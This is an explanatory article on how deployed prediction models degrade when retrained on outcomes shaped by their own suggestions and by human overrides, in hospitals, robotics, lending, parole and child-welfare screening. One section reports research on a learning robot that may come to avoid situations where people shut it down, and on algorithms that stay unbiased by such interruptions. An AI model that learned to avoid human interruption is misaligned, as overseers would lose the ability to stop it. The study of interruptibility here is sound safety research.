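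Few studies retrain the model on labels that people made with its help. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) gave annotators personal models and retrained them on the annotators' decisions as they worked. After 40 decisions, every personal model disagreed with the original on ten or more posts. The models had quickly picked up individual habits, but this did not always lead annotators to accept more suggestions. One annotator accepted fewer as the model adapted.

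In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) simulated the worst case, in which nobody corrects the model. Their model predicted which intensive-care patients would die within 48 hours, and they retrained it year by year through two decades of hospital data. Whenever the model raised a false alarm, they changed the patient's label to "died", as if doctors had believed the alarm and stopped treatment. The model got worse at predicting the true outcomes, while its performance on the altered labels could look stable or even improve. A silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model without showing its predictions to staff, cannot reveal this problem because hidden predictions don't affect the labels.

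The same simulation gives some evidence that overrides can help. In one version, the model raised false alarms for 20% of the patients who would survive, but a random half of these errors were corrected before they reached the labels. This model's performance declined considerably less than that of a model with a 10% false-alarm rate and no corrections, although about the same number of wrong labels entered the first update. Adam and colleagues explain that random corrections remove some errors of every kind, whereas a stricter alarm threshold removes only the borderline ones. Real overrides are not random, so they would protect the data less if people kept missing the same kind of error.

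### What repeated retraining converges to

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, examines what happens when a model strongly influences its own labels. The theory divides the average label for a case into two parts:

label = α × *S* + β × prediction

*S* is the stable signal, whatever would affect the label regardless of the model. For a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video, *S* might be the video's quality. The platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently, so the prediction also affects how long people watch. β measures the strength of that effect.

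If the developer repeatedly trains the model to minimise its squared error on the latest labels, each new prediction is:

new prediction = (α × *S* + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

Here δ sets the strength of regularization, a penalty on large predictions that developers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data. In this setting, it weakens the feedback. Each retraining multiplies the remaining influence of the first model by β/(1 + δ), so the predictions settle only if that number is between −1 and 1. If β is 1.5 and there is no penalty, the first model's influence grows by half each time. With δ = 1, it shrinks by a quarter each time, and the predictions settle at:

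α × *S* / (1 + δ − β)

In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90% on how a platform ranks its items and 10% on their quality. Repeated retraining still eventually makes the ranking match quality. After 22 rounds, less than a tenth of the first model's influence remains.

This result is reassuring about the order of the predictions more than their size. The final prediction is a multiple of the stable signal, so it can rank every item correctly and still be far too high or too low. The order can also be wrong if people rely on the model more in some cases than in others, because the multiplier then varies from case to case.

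### How a habit of two minutes becomes an error of ten

A stable signal can also include a human bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scheduler books each operation according to this rule:

booking = 0.2 × true duration + 0.8 × suggestion + 2

This scheduler relies heavily on the model, has some knowledge of how long the operation will take, and habitually adds 2 minutes to be safe. Unlike the scheduler who halved her errors every month, she never changes this habit. The developer uses her bookings as labels.

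For an operation that takes 100 minutes, the model starts with the correct suggestion. She books 102, so the next version suggests 102. She then books 103.6, and the following versions suggest 103.6, 104.9 and 105.9. After ten retrainings, the suggestion is 108.9 minutes. It settles where the booking equals the suggestion:

*x* = 0.2 × 100 + 0.8*x* + 2, so *x* = 110

The final error is 10 minutes, five times the 2 minutes she habitually adds. In Hardt's terms, the part of the label that does not depend on the model is 0.2 × true duration + 2. With repeated retraining, the model gradually learns all of this part, including the 2 minutes, because nothing in the bookings distinguishes them from the true duration.

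In general, the final error equals the habit divided by the share of the decision that doesn't come from the suggestion. For a habit of 2 minutes:

| Weight on the suggestion | Weight on the truth | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 minutes |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 minutes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 20 minutes |

At a weight of 1, the error never settles, as with the earlier scheduler who added 10 minutes to every suggestion.

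By the end, the model suggests 110 minutes and the scheduler books 110, because her knowledge of the true duration lowers the booking by 2 minutes and her habit raises it by 2. The log would show no overrides and perfect predictions of her bookings, even though she books 10 minutes too many whenever the true duration is 100 minutes.

Regularization does not solve this. A penalty of δ = 0.02 would bring the suggestion for a 100-minute operation back to 100 minutes, but the model would suggest 54.5 minutes for a 50-minute operation and 190.9 minutes for a 200-minute one. These errors remain because the penalty shrinks every prediction by the same percentage, while the habit adds the same number of minutes to each.

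Whether the error matters depends on how the hospital uses the suggestions. If it only wants to know which operations will take longest, adding 10 minutes to every suggestion does no harm, because their order stays the same. But if the scheduler adds her 2 minutes only for one surgeon, the suggestions for that surgeon's 95-minute operations will eventually reach 105 minutes, and those operations will be wrongly ranked as longer than a colleague's 100-minute ones.

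### Why robots can learn from corrections

The best evidence that overrides can be good training data comes from robotics. In many experiments, a person watches a robot arm, takes over when it is failing, and then hands back control. The researchers then retrain the robot on the recording.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built a system of this kind called Sirius. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, compared it with their own system on four tasks: pouring marbles, hanging up a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. Over three rounds of work with retraining in between, ARMADA's success rate rose by 25.9% on average, more than four times the gain with Sirius. The rate at which people had to intervene fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and 8.8 with Sirius. Both systems improved by learning from overrides, but how much they improved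 depended on how the researchers collected and used those overrides.

These corrections are informative partly because anyone can see whether they worked, for example by checking that the mug is on the hook. In Liu and colleagues' system, the operator helped until the robot completed the task, so every recording ended in success. Nobody can tell whether a scheduler's booking was right unless someone also records how long the operation took.

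The timing of a correction is also informative, because when a person takes over, the robot has probably just done something wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore labelled each recorded action as a demonstration, an ordinary robot action, an intervention, or part of the roughly two seconds before an intervention. In training, they gave interventions half of the weight and ignored the actions from those two seconds. The robot performed worse when they removed the special treatment of any one category. It also performed worse when interventions got more than half of the weight, probably because the training data became less varied.

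ARMADA's main advantage was that it could rewind. If the robot dropped the mug, it returned to an earlier position while a person put the mug back. The person could then demonstrate the right movement from a situation the robot would meet again, instead of struggling with a mug lying on its side. Without rewinding, retraining helped noticeably less.

Short corrections can be more useful than long ones. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), robots improved more from targeted interventions than from additional demonstrations of the whole task, even though the interventions used about 74% less recorded control time. If the operator kept control after the robot had recovered, the extra recording diluted the correction with situations the robot could already handle.

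Even in robotics, a correction is often not the best possible action. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The supervisors tended to step in after progress had stalled rather than at a particular bad move. Their corrections were worse on average than full human demonstrations, and sometimes followed a different strategy from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the other side.

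Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a hint. Their method gives the robot a bonus for trying what the person did, but separately estimates each action's value based only on whether the task succeeds. As people intervene less, the bonus fades and success alone guides the robot. The method achieved success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods. It works because the researchers could measure success separately from the corrections, which the company with the diagnostic model cannot do.

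Reducing overrides is also a poor goal by itself. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives the example of a craft that has to land, which can avoid interventions either by landing well or by never going near the ground. Similarly, doctors might rarely override a risk score that made only cautious, unremarkable predictions, but they might also find it of little use.

Finally, corrections cannot teach a model to use information it doesn't have. After retraining, ARMADA still failed when it misjudged how a mug was rotated, and Yu and colleagues doubt that more corrections would fully solve this. Likewise, a doctor may override the readmission model for patients she knows aren't taking their medicine. Her overrides can only teach the model that patients with similar records are at higher risk, including those who do take their medicine.

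### What the person may never find out

People may not be able to tell reliably when they were right to override a machine, so they may be unable to correct their own habits. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows mathematically why. It models someone who supervises a machine on a long series of important decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and who learns whether the machine was right only after deciding to act.

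If the model recommends a biopsy and the doctor performs one, the result shows whether the model was right. If she overrides the recommendation and sends the patient home, there is no result, and she learns nothing about the model or her own judgement. When she overrides the model because she doubts it, she therefore collects less of the evidence that could show whether her doubts are justified.

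In this model, the doctor may keep overruling the machine forever, without ever ignoring it completely or finding out which of them is better. She may also come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't. More experience does not necessarily help, because her decisions determine which cases she learns from. A developer who trains only on biopsy results is missing the same cases.

### Keeping better records

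The first remedy is to stop storing only the final decision. For a single operation, a hospital could record four things:

| What to record | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | 90 minutes | Measuring how strongly the model influences bookings |
| Booking | 100 minutes | Showing the size and direction of the override |
| Reason | A trainee is operating | Finding information that the model lacks |
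| Verified outcome | 104 minutes | Training and testing the model |

With all four, the developer can train on 104 instead of 100 and could add "trainee operating" to the model's inputs. If people often give only "to be safe" as the reason, that suggests a habit the next model should not learn.

Evidence from robotics supports distinguishing the model's suggestions from people's overrides in the training data. In *Training in Deployment* (2026), a robot learned from recordings that marked whether a person or the model had chosen each action. On the one task where the researchers tested alternatives, the robot made less progress when they either removed these marks or trained it only on the actions people carried out during deployment.

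When verifying every outcome is too expensive, Sühr and colleagues suggest having outside experts confirm diagnoses, following up with patients, or at least training only on cases where the decision is probably right. The last option is the cheapest but also the riskiest, because the cases everyone feels sure about may be the easy ones, or the ones where the doctor agreed with the model.

A second remedy is to collect some judgements that people make without seeing the model's suggestion. *Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that begins in a "Silent Observer" phase, in which the person decides alone and the system records both that decision and its own hidden answer. The system starts to show its answers only after it has recorded enough cases and scored high enough when its answers are compared with the person's decisions.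 But those decisions are free of the system's influence only during this phase, so an organisation that keeps retraining would need to keep hiding some suggestions.

The scheduling example shows how much each remedy could help. Suppose the developer replaces a random share of the ordinary labels, either with bookings that the scheduler made without a suggestion or with true durations. Without a suggestion, she books the true duration plus her usual 2 minutes. The model's final error would be:

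| Share of labels replaced | With unassisted bookings | With true durations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 10% | 7.1 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| 20% | 5.6 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| 50% | 3.3 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| All | 2 minutes | 0 minutes |

Unassisted bookings stop the model from amplifying the scheduler's habit but cannot remove it. True durations can remove it, but mixing in only a few leaves most of the error in place. Hardt proved that, for language models trained partly on their own output, even a small fixed share of fresh real data is eventually enough to remove the error. That result doesn't carry over here because the proof assumes that the rest of the data copies the model's output exactly, whereas the scheduler adds 2 minutes to it.

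A small verified sample is more useful for measuring the error than for diluting it. If the hospital checked a random 10% of operations and found that the model's suggestions were 10 minutes too long on average, the developer could subtract 10 minutes from every suggestion. The sample has to be random, though. If staff checked only the operations that ran late, they would conclude that the suggestions were too short.

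Random choice can also help when a model's advice determines which outcomes are observed. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) tested this with models that predict laboratory results so that doctors can skip unnecessary tests. If a doctor skips a test, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. The simulations added some randomness to the alerts and gave more weight to results from cases that were less likely to be tested. This recovered the models' true performance. For example, if doctors still ran a random one in ten of the tests that the model would have cancelled, each of those results would count ten times.

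An extra blood test costs little, but hiding a sepsis alert from a doctor could kill a patient. Where withholding advice is too dangerous, the doctor could record her own estimate before seeing the model's. That would give the developer an unassisted judgement for every case and still let the doctor change her mind, though it would take her a few more seconds per patient.

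## When an override changes or erases the outcome the model would learn from

A hospital can train its scheduling model on the true length of each operation because the booking does not change how long the surgeon needs. Many other decisions, such as enrolling a patient in a programme that prevents a readmission, change the outcome. In lending and parole, the decision can remove the outcome altogether. If a bank refuses a loan, for example, it cannot observe whether the applicant would have repaid it.

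### A success that looks like a false alarm

Suppose a model flags 100 patients as high-risk, and 40 of them would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 deteriorations, so the hospital records only the other 10. If the developer retrains the model on these records without the treatment data, the model learns that such patients have a 10% risk of deteriorating.

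Now suppose that the hospital treats patients like these only if their predicted risk is at least 20%, and that the developer retrains the model each year on the latest year's records:

| Year | Predicted risk | Treatment | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 10 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 40 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | 10% | No | 40 |

Over four years, 100 patients deteriorate, compared with 40 if the developer had never retrained the model. Each prediction would be accurate if care stayed as it was the previous year, but acting on the prediction changes the care and makes the prediction wrong.

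Doctors can protect patients by overriding the low-risk prediction in year 2. If they treat all 100 patients, 10 deteriorate, which is the number the model predicted. The treatment keeps 30 others from deteriorating, and the remaining 60 would have stayed well without it. An auditor would see that 90 patients stayed well and might conclude that 90 of the overrides were unnecessary. If the hospital then discouraged such overrides, 30 more patients a year would deteriorate.

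When doctors instead dismiss a high-risk alert and don't treat the patient, the data is cleaner because the hospital finds out what happens without treatment. The hospital therefore learns most about untreated risk from the overrides that are most dangerous for patients.

### When repeated updates settle and when they swing

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses this cycle mathematically. A new risk score estimates how likely the outcome is when doctors act on the old score. Once the developer replaces the old score, doctors no longer act on it, so the estimate is biased. Liley and colleagues call this "naive updating" and compare it to measuring the risk of influenza after a successful vaccination campaign, finding it low and concluding that nobody needs the vaccine.

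The bias can also affect what a model learns about a particular cause. Suppose a score shows that a drug raises the risk of an emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. If the developer trains the next score on prescriptions from January and admissions from later that year, many patients listed as taking the drug will have stopped before it could harm them, so the new score will underestimate the drug's danger.

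The main theorem in the paper relies on several assumptions:

- Each round has new patients, but the underlying risks and the doctors' response to any given score stay the same.
- The developer trains only on the latest round, using patient data from before the treatment and outcomes from after it.
- A higher score leads to more treatment, which lowers the risk, and both effects are smooth.
- Each new score perfectly estimates the risk under the care that the old score led to.

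Under these assumptions, a higher score in one round always leads to a lower score in the next. A simple invented case is:

next score = 40% − *s* × current score

Here *s* is how strongly the score affects the outcome through treatment. If *s* is 0.5, the scores run 40%, 20%, 30%, 25%, 27.5% and settle at about 26.7%. If *s* is 1, they alternate between 40% and 0% forever. Liley and colleagues prove a general version, in which there is one score that would stay the same from one round to the next. If a small rise in the score near that point lowers the next score by at least as much, the scores end up alternating between two values, unless they start exactly at that point. The scores settle if treatment responds weakly enough to the score and risk responds weakly enough to treatment.

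The 100-patient example does not meet the smoothness assumption, because treatment switches on abruptly at 20%, but it swings for the same reason. The theorem also assumes perfect estimates, so more data or a better training method would not stop the swings.

Even a score that settles can be a poor guide to treatment. Suppose one group of patients has an untreated risk of 40% and responds to treatment as in the formula with *s* = 0.5, while another has a risk of 30% that treatment cannot change. The scores settle at 26.7% for the first group and 30% for the second. Both are accurate, but a hospital that prioritises the highest scores will favour the patients it cannot help. Liley and colleagues prove that naive updating does not in general make the best use of limited treatment.

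Retraining on outcomes that doctors have changed can also make a better method look worse. In an example simulated by Liley and colleagues, a crude first model gave every patient one of two risk estimates, and its average error was 12.4 percentage points. A more flexible model would have had an average error of 5.6 points if nobody had acted on the first model's estimates. When the researchers trained it on outcomes from after doctors had acted, its error was 19.7 points. A hospital that compared 12.4 with 19.7 might go back to the crude method. The researchers recommend training both methods on data from the same period before comparing them.

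### When a false alarm comes true

A prediction can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call this a self-fulfilling loop. They use "self-negating" for cases where the response to the prediction prevents the predicted outcome.

Adam and colleagues simulated the self-fulfilling case, in which doctors believe false alarms, stop treatment and so cause the predicted deaths. They deliberately left out correct alarms that prevent a death, which they consider a different problem with different solutions. Their first study, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), used the records of about 31,000 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom died. A model retrained every year on correct labels did better than one trained on the first two years and never updated.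 But when false alarms changed the labels, the retrained model did worse than the one that was never updated.

The damage did not show up in one common measure of accuracy, how well the model ranks patients. In a test that began with false alarms for 20% of survivors, the model's ranking stayed about as good as before, even when judged against the true outcomes, but its false-alarm rate kept rising. The researchers reset the alarm threshold after each update to bring the rate back to 20%, but they had to calculate that rate partly from the altered labels.

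As a simplified example, suppose 900 of 1,000 patients would survive, and the model raises false alarms for 180 of them (20%). If all 180 then die, the hospital records only 720 survivors. To get a false-alarm rate of 20% on these records, the developer lowers the threshold until the model flags 144 of the 720. In the next group of 1,000 patients, the model flags 180 + 144 = 324 of the 900 who would survive, or 36%. After two more rounds, the true false-alarm rate is 59%, although the developer measured 20% every time and the model's ranking of patients never changed. In the study, the researchers also used the original, unaltered data to set the threshold, which slows the increase.

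As with the random corrections in the later study, the model deteriorated more slowly when the simulated doctors overrode some of its predictions. The researchers also simulated doctors whose trust fell as the model's false-alarm rate rose. This helped with one type of model but not with a random forest. The simulated doctors judged the model by its performance on the original data. The random forest's false-alarm rate on that data fell as its threshold rose, so they trusted it more while it was getting worse on new patients. Real doctors could make the same mistake if they relied on an old validation report.

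In the later study, Adam and colleagues found that choices made before deployment also affect later performance. A threshold chosen to maximise a standard accuracy score produced false alarms for 19% of survivors, while a more cautious threshold that still met a minimum standard produced them for 9%. The model with the more cautious threshold performed better on average in the later years. With a 20% false-alarm rate, large neural networks deteriorated faster than a simple model because they are better at memorising wrong labels.

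In most of these simulations, every false alarm led to the death of a patient who would otherwise have lived. Most real false alarms lead to extra tests or closer monitoring, which do not change a survivor's recorded outcome to death.

### What happens when treatment works only occasionally

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated models that help patients, using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. In their main test, a model predicted death, and a chosen share of its correct alarms led doctors to prevent the death. They then changed those patients' labels from "died" to "survived" and retrained the model. Each time, they set the threshold so that the model caught 90% of deaths.

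When doctors prevented only 5% of the deaths that the model correctly predicted, one retraining reduced the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged from 44% to 27%. The model also became worse at ranking patients, placing those who died above those who survived 74% of the time, down from 82%. Performance then roughly stabilised. Averaged over all the retrainings, the model correctly left 60% of survivors unflagged when it had no effect on care, 48% when doctors prevented 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, and 41% when they prevented half.

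These figures probably overstate the damage from successful treatment alone, because the simulation also assumed that doctors neglected some patients whom the model called low-risk, so that 1% of those who would have survived died. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die. The model correctly flags 90 of them, and preventing 5% of those deaths changes about 4.5 labels. It also correctly leaves 44% of the 900 survivors unflagged, and if 1% of them die from neglect, about 4 labels change. Deaths from neglect are especially harmful to this measure, because the developer has to lower the threshold to catch deaths among patients who look healthy. The neglect would help explain why preventing ten times as many deaths made only a moderate difference. However, Vaid and colleagues report that retraining impaired models even with little or no neglect.

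Treatment prompted by one model can also distort the training data for another. In a second test, doctors used a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and the researchers then trained a new model to predict death. The training data had 1,074 deaths, 404 of them within 72 hours of a kidney injury. If the first model's alerts helped doctors prevent half of the kidney injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of the deaths disappeared from the data. The new model then correctly left 54% of survivors unflagged, compared with 63% if the first model had never influenced care. A hospital's first mortality model could therefore have this problem even if it has never been retrained.

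The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), concludes that no updating method seems to work in every case.

### Telling successful treatment from changing conditions

Recent reviews treat the feedback from predictions to outcomes as an established mechanism, but they do not settle how much damage it does in hospitals. Fybish and Susnjak's main examples, a readmission model and a mortality model, illustrate the mechanism without measuring its effects.

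Successful treatment can also look like an ordinary change in patients. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical models deteriorate, describes a study of seven kidney injury models over nine years. The models still ranked patients well, but their risk estimates drifted away from the recorded rates. The researchers attributed this to changes in how common the injury was and in how patients' characteristics related to it. Treatment that prevented some injuries could produce the same pattern.

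If the injury has become rarer for reasons unrelated to the model, the developer should lower the model's risk estimates. But if doctors are preventing it because of the model's alerts, lower estimates could lead them to stop. Liley and colleagues describe naive updating as treating the effect of this prevention as though the underlying risk had fallen.

A hospital may have time to investigate before it retrains. Guan and colleagues also cite a study of 1.83 million Maryland discharge records in which models predicting in-hospital death remained useful for more than a year after training.

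### Loans and paroles that never happened

A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether it was right. The same is true of a doctor who decides against a biopsy or a parole board that keeps someone in prison. If an organisation follows its model strictly, the next version can learn only from people whom the current version approved, so a mistaken refusal produces no evidence that could correct it.

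Copus, Spackman and Laqueur (2025), in *Error in the Loop*, argue that overrides can help with this problem even when they are mistakes. They accept evidence that algorithms often decide better than people and that most human overrides are errors. But overriding a refusal gives the organisation an outcome it would not otherwise have seen, while overriding an approval loses it one. They therefore propose allowing people to override only refusals, where the public also most wants human oversight.

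The researchers tested the idea on data about parole, credit and law-school admissions. In all three, simulated overrides of refusals made the newly generated data significantly more predictive.

The two kinds of override differ greatly in their value for retraining. Suppose a bank's model approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and refuses the other 300. If staff override 30 refusals, the bank gets its first 30 repayment records from the kind of applicant it normally refuses. If they override 30 approvals, it loses 30 records but still has 670 from the kind it normally approves.

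Staff chose which refused applicants to approve, though, so the new records are not a fair sample. Suppose the model predicted that 40% of the refused applicants would default, but only 6 of the 30 whom staff approved (20%) do. The model may have been too harsh, or staff may have noticed which applicants had just found a better job. If the developer assumes the model was too harsh and the next model approves many similar applicants, losses could rise. Staff who choose almost at random would give the developer a fairer sample than staff who choose well, so overrides made with less skill can produce better training data.

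An override can affect whether a loan is repaid as well as who receives it. Fybish and Susnjak point out that charging a risky applicant a higher interest rate makes default more likely. If staff overrode refusals but charged those applicants more, the records would overstate the risk of lending to them on normal terms.

The proposal has drawbacks. If the model's 40% estimate were right and staff chose at random, 12 of the 30 loans would fail. In parole, a released prisoner may commit a new crime against someone other than the decision-maker. Forbidding people to override approvals would also prevent some good decisions, such as keeping a prisoner in custody after a threat that isn't in the model's data. The case for the proposal is strongest where a wrong approval does limited, reversible harm.

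### Learners that interruptions do not bias

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more by going outside to carry boxes in. Half of the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. These interruptions lower the average reward for going outside, so the robot may learn to stay in. Under certain conditions, some learning algorithms can avoid learning from the effects of such overrides.

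Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if any bias from interruptions disappears over time, so that it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that a standard algorithm called Q-learning has this property under certain conditions, while a similar one called Sarsa does not unless the developer modifies it. The difference lies in how each algorithm calculates the value of an action:

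Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ is the weight given to future rewards. Suppose an action earns 1 point, the best next action is worth 10, and γ is 0.5. If a person interrupts and forces a next action worth 0, Q-learning still calculates the first action's value as 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, but Sarsa calculates it as 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. With Sarsa, the interruption lowers the value of the action before it.

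The theorem requires that the number of situations be finite, that the agent be able to reach each situation from any other, and that it try every action in every situation infinitely often. Interruptions must therefore sometimes fail to take effect, although the chance that they work can rise towards 100% over time. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies the harder case of several agents learning at once.

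These conditions are difficult to meet in a hospital. Trying every action would mean leaving some high-risk patients untreated and not carrying out some of the doctors' overrides. Q-learning works regardless of who chose an action, but it still needs data on what each action leads to. The theorem also assumes that the designers specified the right reward, so the agent has nothing to learn from being interrupted. Doctors often override a model because they have information it lacks, and a model that ignored their overrides entirely would lose that information.

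### Recording the treatment

The most basic remedy is to record whether each patient received the treatment, so that a developer could estimate risk separately with and without it. When *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* appeared, Vaid urged health systems to track everyone affected by a model's predictions (Mount Sinai, *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*).

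This works only if the records include comparable patients who were not treated. In the first year of the worked example, doctors treated everyone, so the records contain no untreated outcomes. Suppose instead that they override the alert for 20 patients who look healthier than the rest and leave them untreated, and 4 of them (20%) deteriorate. Of the 80 treated patients, 36 would have deteriorated without treatment, but only 9 do (11%). The developer might conclude that treatment reduces the risk from 20% to 11%, which is less than half, when it actually prevents three-quarters of deteriorations. To correct this error, the developer would need to know what made the 20 patients look healthier.

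In simulations, Vaid and colleagues added an input that showed whether doctors had acted on a prediction for the patient. The models tended to rely too heavily on this input, and their performance on later patients fell.

Another option is to leave out patients whose treatment the model influenced. Adam and colleagues found in 2020 that the best practical method was to drop every new patient the model had flagged. Randomly dropping enough recorded deaths to offset the suspicious rise in their number worked nearly as well. Dropping only the flagged patients about whom the model was least confident did worse than both. But dropping all the flagged patients removes any new data about the people for whom the model matters most. Vaid and colleagues also warn that it leaves fewer examples of outcomes that are already rare, and Orseau and Armstrong note that deleting interrupted episodes can itself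 introduce bias.

### Modelling the effect of treatment

If the developer knows how well a treatment works, for example from a clinical trial, the untreated risk can be estimated as:

untreated risk = recorded risk / (1 − share of deteriorations prevented)

In the worked example, this gives 10% / (1 − 0.75) = 40%, the right answer. But the result depends heavily on the assumed effect:

| Assumed share prevented | Estimated untreated risk |
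|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 75% | 40% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% |

The more effective the treatment, the more a small error matters. Doctors may also respond to an alert in several ways at once, such as changing a drug, ordering tests and visiting more often, and there may be no trial of that combination. Liley and colleagues note that a full causal model requires either knowing how doctors respond to the score or measuring patients several times in each round. They think this is often impractical.

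A simpler option is to keep using the old score and add the new one to it. In the worked example, doctors would keep treating patients because the first model put their risk at 40%, and would interpret the second model's 10% as the risk that remains after treatment. This avoids the mistake of withdrawing a treatment because it worked. But Liley and colleagues show that, in simple cases, adding treatment in response to each new score pushes everyone towards the same level of risk, however much that costs, and that in other cases the scores change chaotically.

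### Keeping older data

The first model's predictions could not have affected outcomes recorded before it was in use. In the simulations of Adam and colleagues, retraining on all past data limited the rise in false alarms, while retraining only on the latest year was among the worst methods. The 2022 study also found that frequent updates did more harm than rare ones only if the developer discarded older records.

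Including older data reduces the problem in the worked example but does not solve it. Suppose the developer starts with one year of untreated patients, of whom 40% deteriorated, and retrains the model each year to predict the average rate across all years so far. After one year of treatment, the predicted risk is 25%, and after two it is 20%, so treatment continues. After three years it is 17.5%, so the hospital stops treating. From then on, the prediction stays close to the 20% threshold, and the hospital leaves patients untreated about one year in three instead of every second year.

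Old records also become misleading as patients and medicine change. Giving them more weight in retraining reduces the model's influence on its own training data but makes the model slower to learn about a new disease or a better drug.

### Held-out groups

Liley and colleagues describe a more direct solution, which is to calculate no score for a randomly chosen group of patients. Doctors treat these patients as they would without the model, so their outcomes show the risk that the model is supposed to predict. Those outcomes also let the hospital check whether successive versions of the model are getting worse, which the other patients' outcomes may not reveal.

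Held-out patients lose any benefit of the score, which is an ethical problem. In the worked example, if doctors would not treat such patients without an alert, about 4 in every 10 held-out patients would deteriorate instead of 1. Ten patients are also too few for a reliable estimate, because the measured risk could easily fall anywhere between 10% and 70% by chance. Holding out 100 would narrow the range to about 30–50%, but about 30 more people would deteriorate than with alerts.

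The harm is smaller if doctors would recognise many of these patients as high-risk without the score, or if the hospital cannot treat everyone anyway. For example, if an outpatient programme has 50 places for 100 patients with similar scores, the hospital could allocate the places by lottery and use the 50 patients without a place as the comparison group. The lottery would not increase the number of patients who go untreated.

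## What has been observed in deployed systems

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate, with the help of a model that scores the risk to the children. For a time, a software fault made some of the scores wrong. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors themselves to see whether staff would catch them.

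*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used these errors to test whether staff could tell when to override the model. A longer paper with the same title (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) repeated the test with a stricter statistical method on 23,626 calls from before and after the model's introduction.

### Staff who saw past a wrong score

The county introduced the model in August 2016. For each child, it estimates the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home and the risk that someone will call about the child again. It converts each risk to a score from 1 to 20, and staff see the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the software flags the call, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

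The model takes its inputs from the county's records on the family. Because of the fault, some database queries returned zero when the true value was higher. The scores were later recalculated from the correct records, so the researchers knew which scores staff should have seen. Most of the original scores were right or nearly right.

Staff did pay attention to the scores. Among calls whose correct score warranted a flag, the share they investigated rose from 65% before the model was introduced to 77% afterward. For all other calls, it fell from 61% to 49%.

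But staff did not follow the scores blindly. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among calls shown with a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Staff seem to have chosen well, since social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low and to 15% of the others. Among calls that should have carried a flag, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the removal score on the screen was more than 12 points too low.

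The later paper makes the result harder to interpret. Fogliato and colleagues compared calls with the same correct score and found that the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the score on the screen was too low. If staff had simply worked out the correct score for themselves, they would have treated a call with a correct score of 17 the same way whether the screen showed 17 or 12. The families whose displayed scores were too low must therefore have differed from the others in some way besides their scores.

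The fault could affect only families with something in their records, because a false zero changes a score only if the true value is not zero. Fogliato and colleagues could also partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the case. Staff may therefore have reacted to signs of danger that even the correct score missed, without noticing that the score was wrong. Such overrides are still useful, but they are weaker evidence that people can detect a model's errors.

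Staff were less successful at overriding scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that the software had flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged calls. Fogliato and colleagues found signs that mistaken flags led to needless investigations, but only 41 calls were flagged by mistake, too few to be sure. Staff had to ask a supervisor to override a flag, which may have discouraged them from doing so.

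An earlier study that Fogliato and colleagues describe found the opposite pattern among judges in Maryland. When clerical mistakes made the recommended sentence for a violent offence too short, the judges became more lenient. When the recommendation was too long, they tended to discount it. People in different jobs seem to catch different errors. If an organisation used such decisions as training labels, the errors people missed would bias the next model in one direction.

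### What the hotline staff had to work with

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why they did so well. Staff could still hear the call and look up the family's records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were not. Many had also learned the job before the county had a model, so they knew how to read those records. Staff who joined later might not know how. The software showed only a score. An explanation of the score might have exposed the false zeros, but staff might also have taken it as a reason not to check the records.

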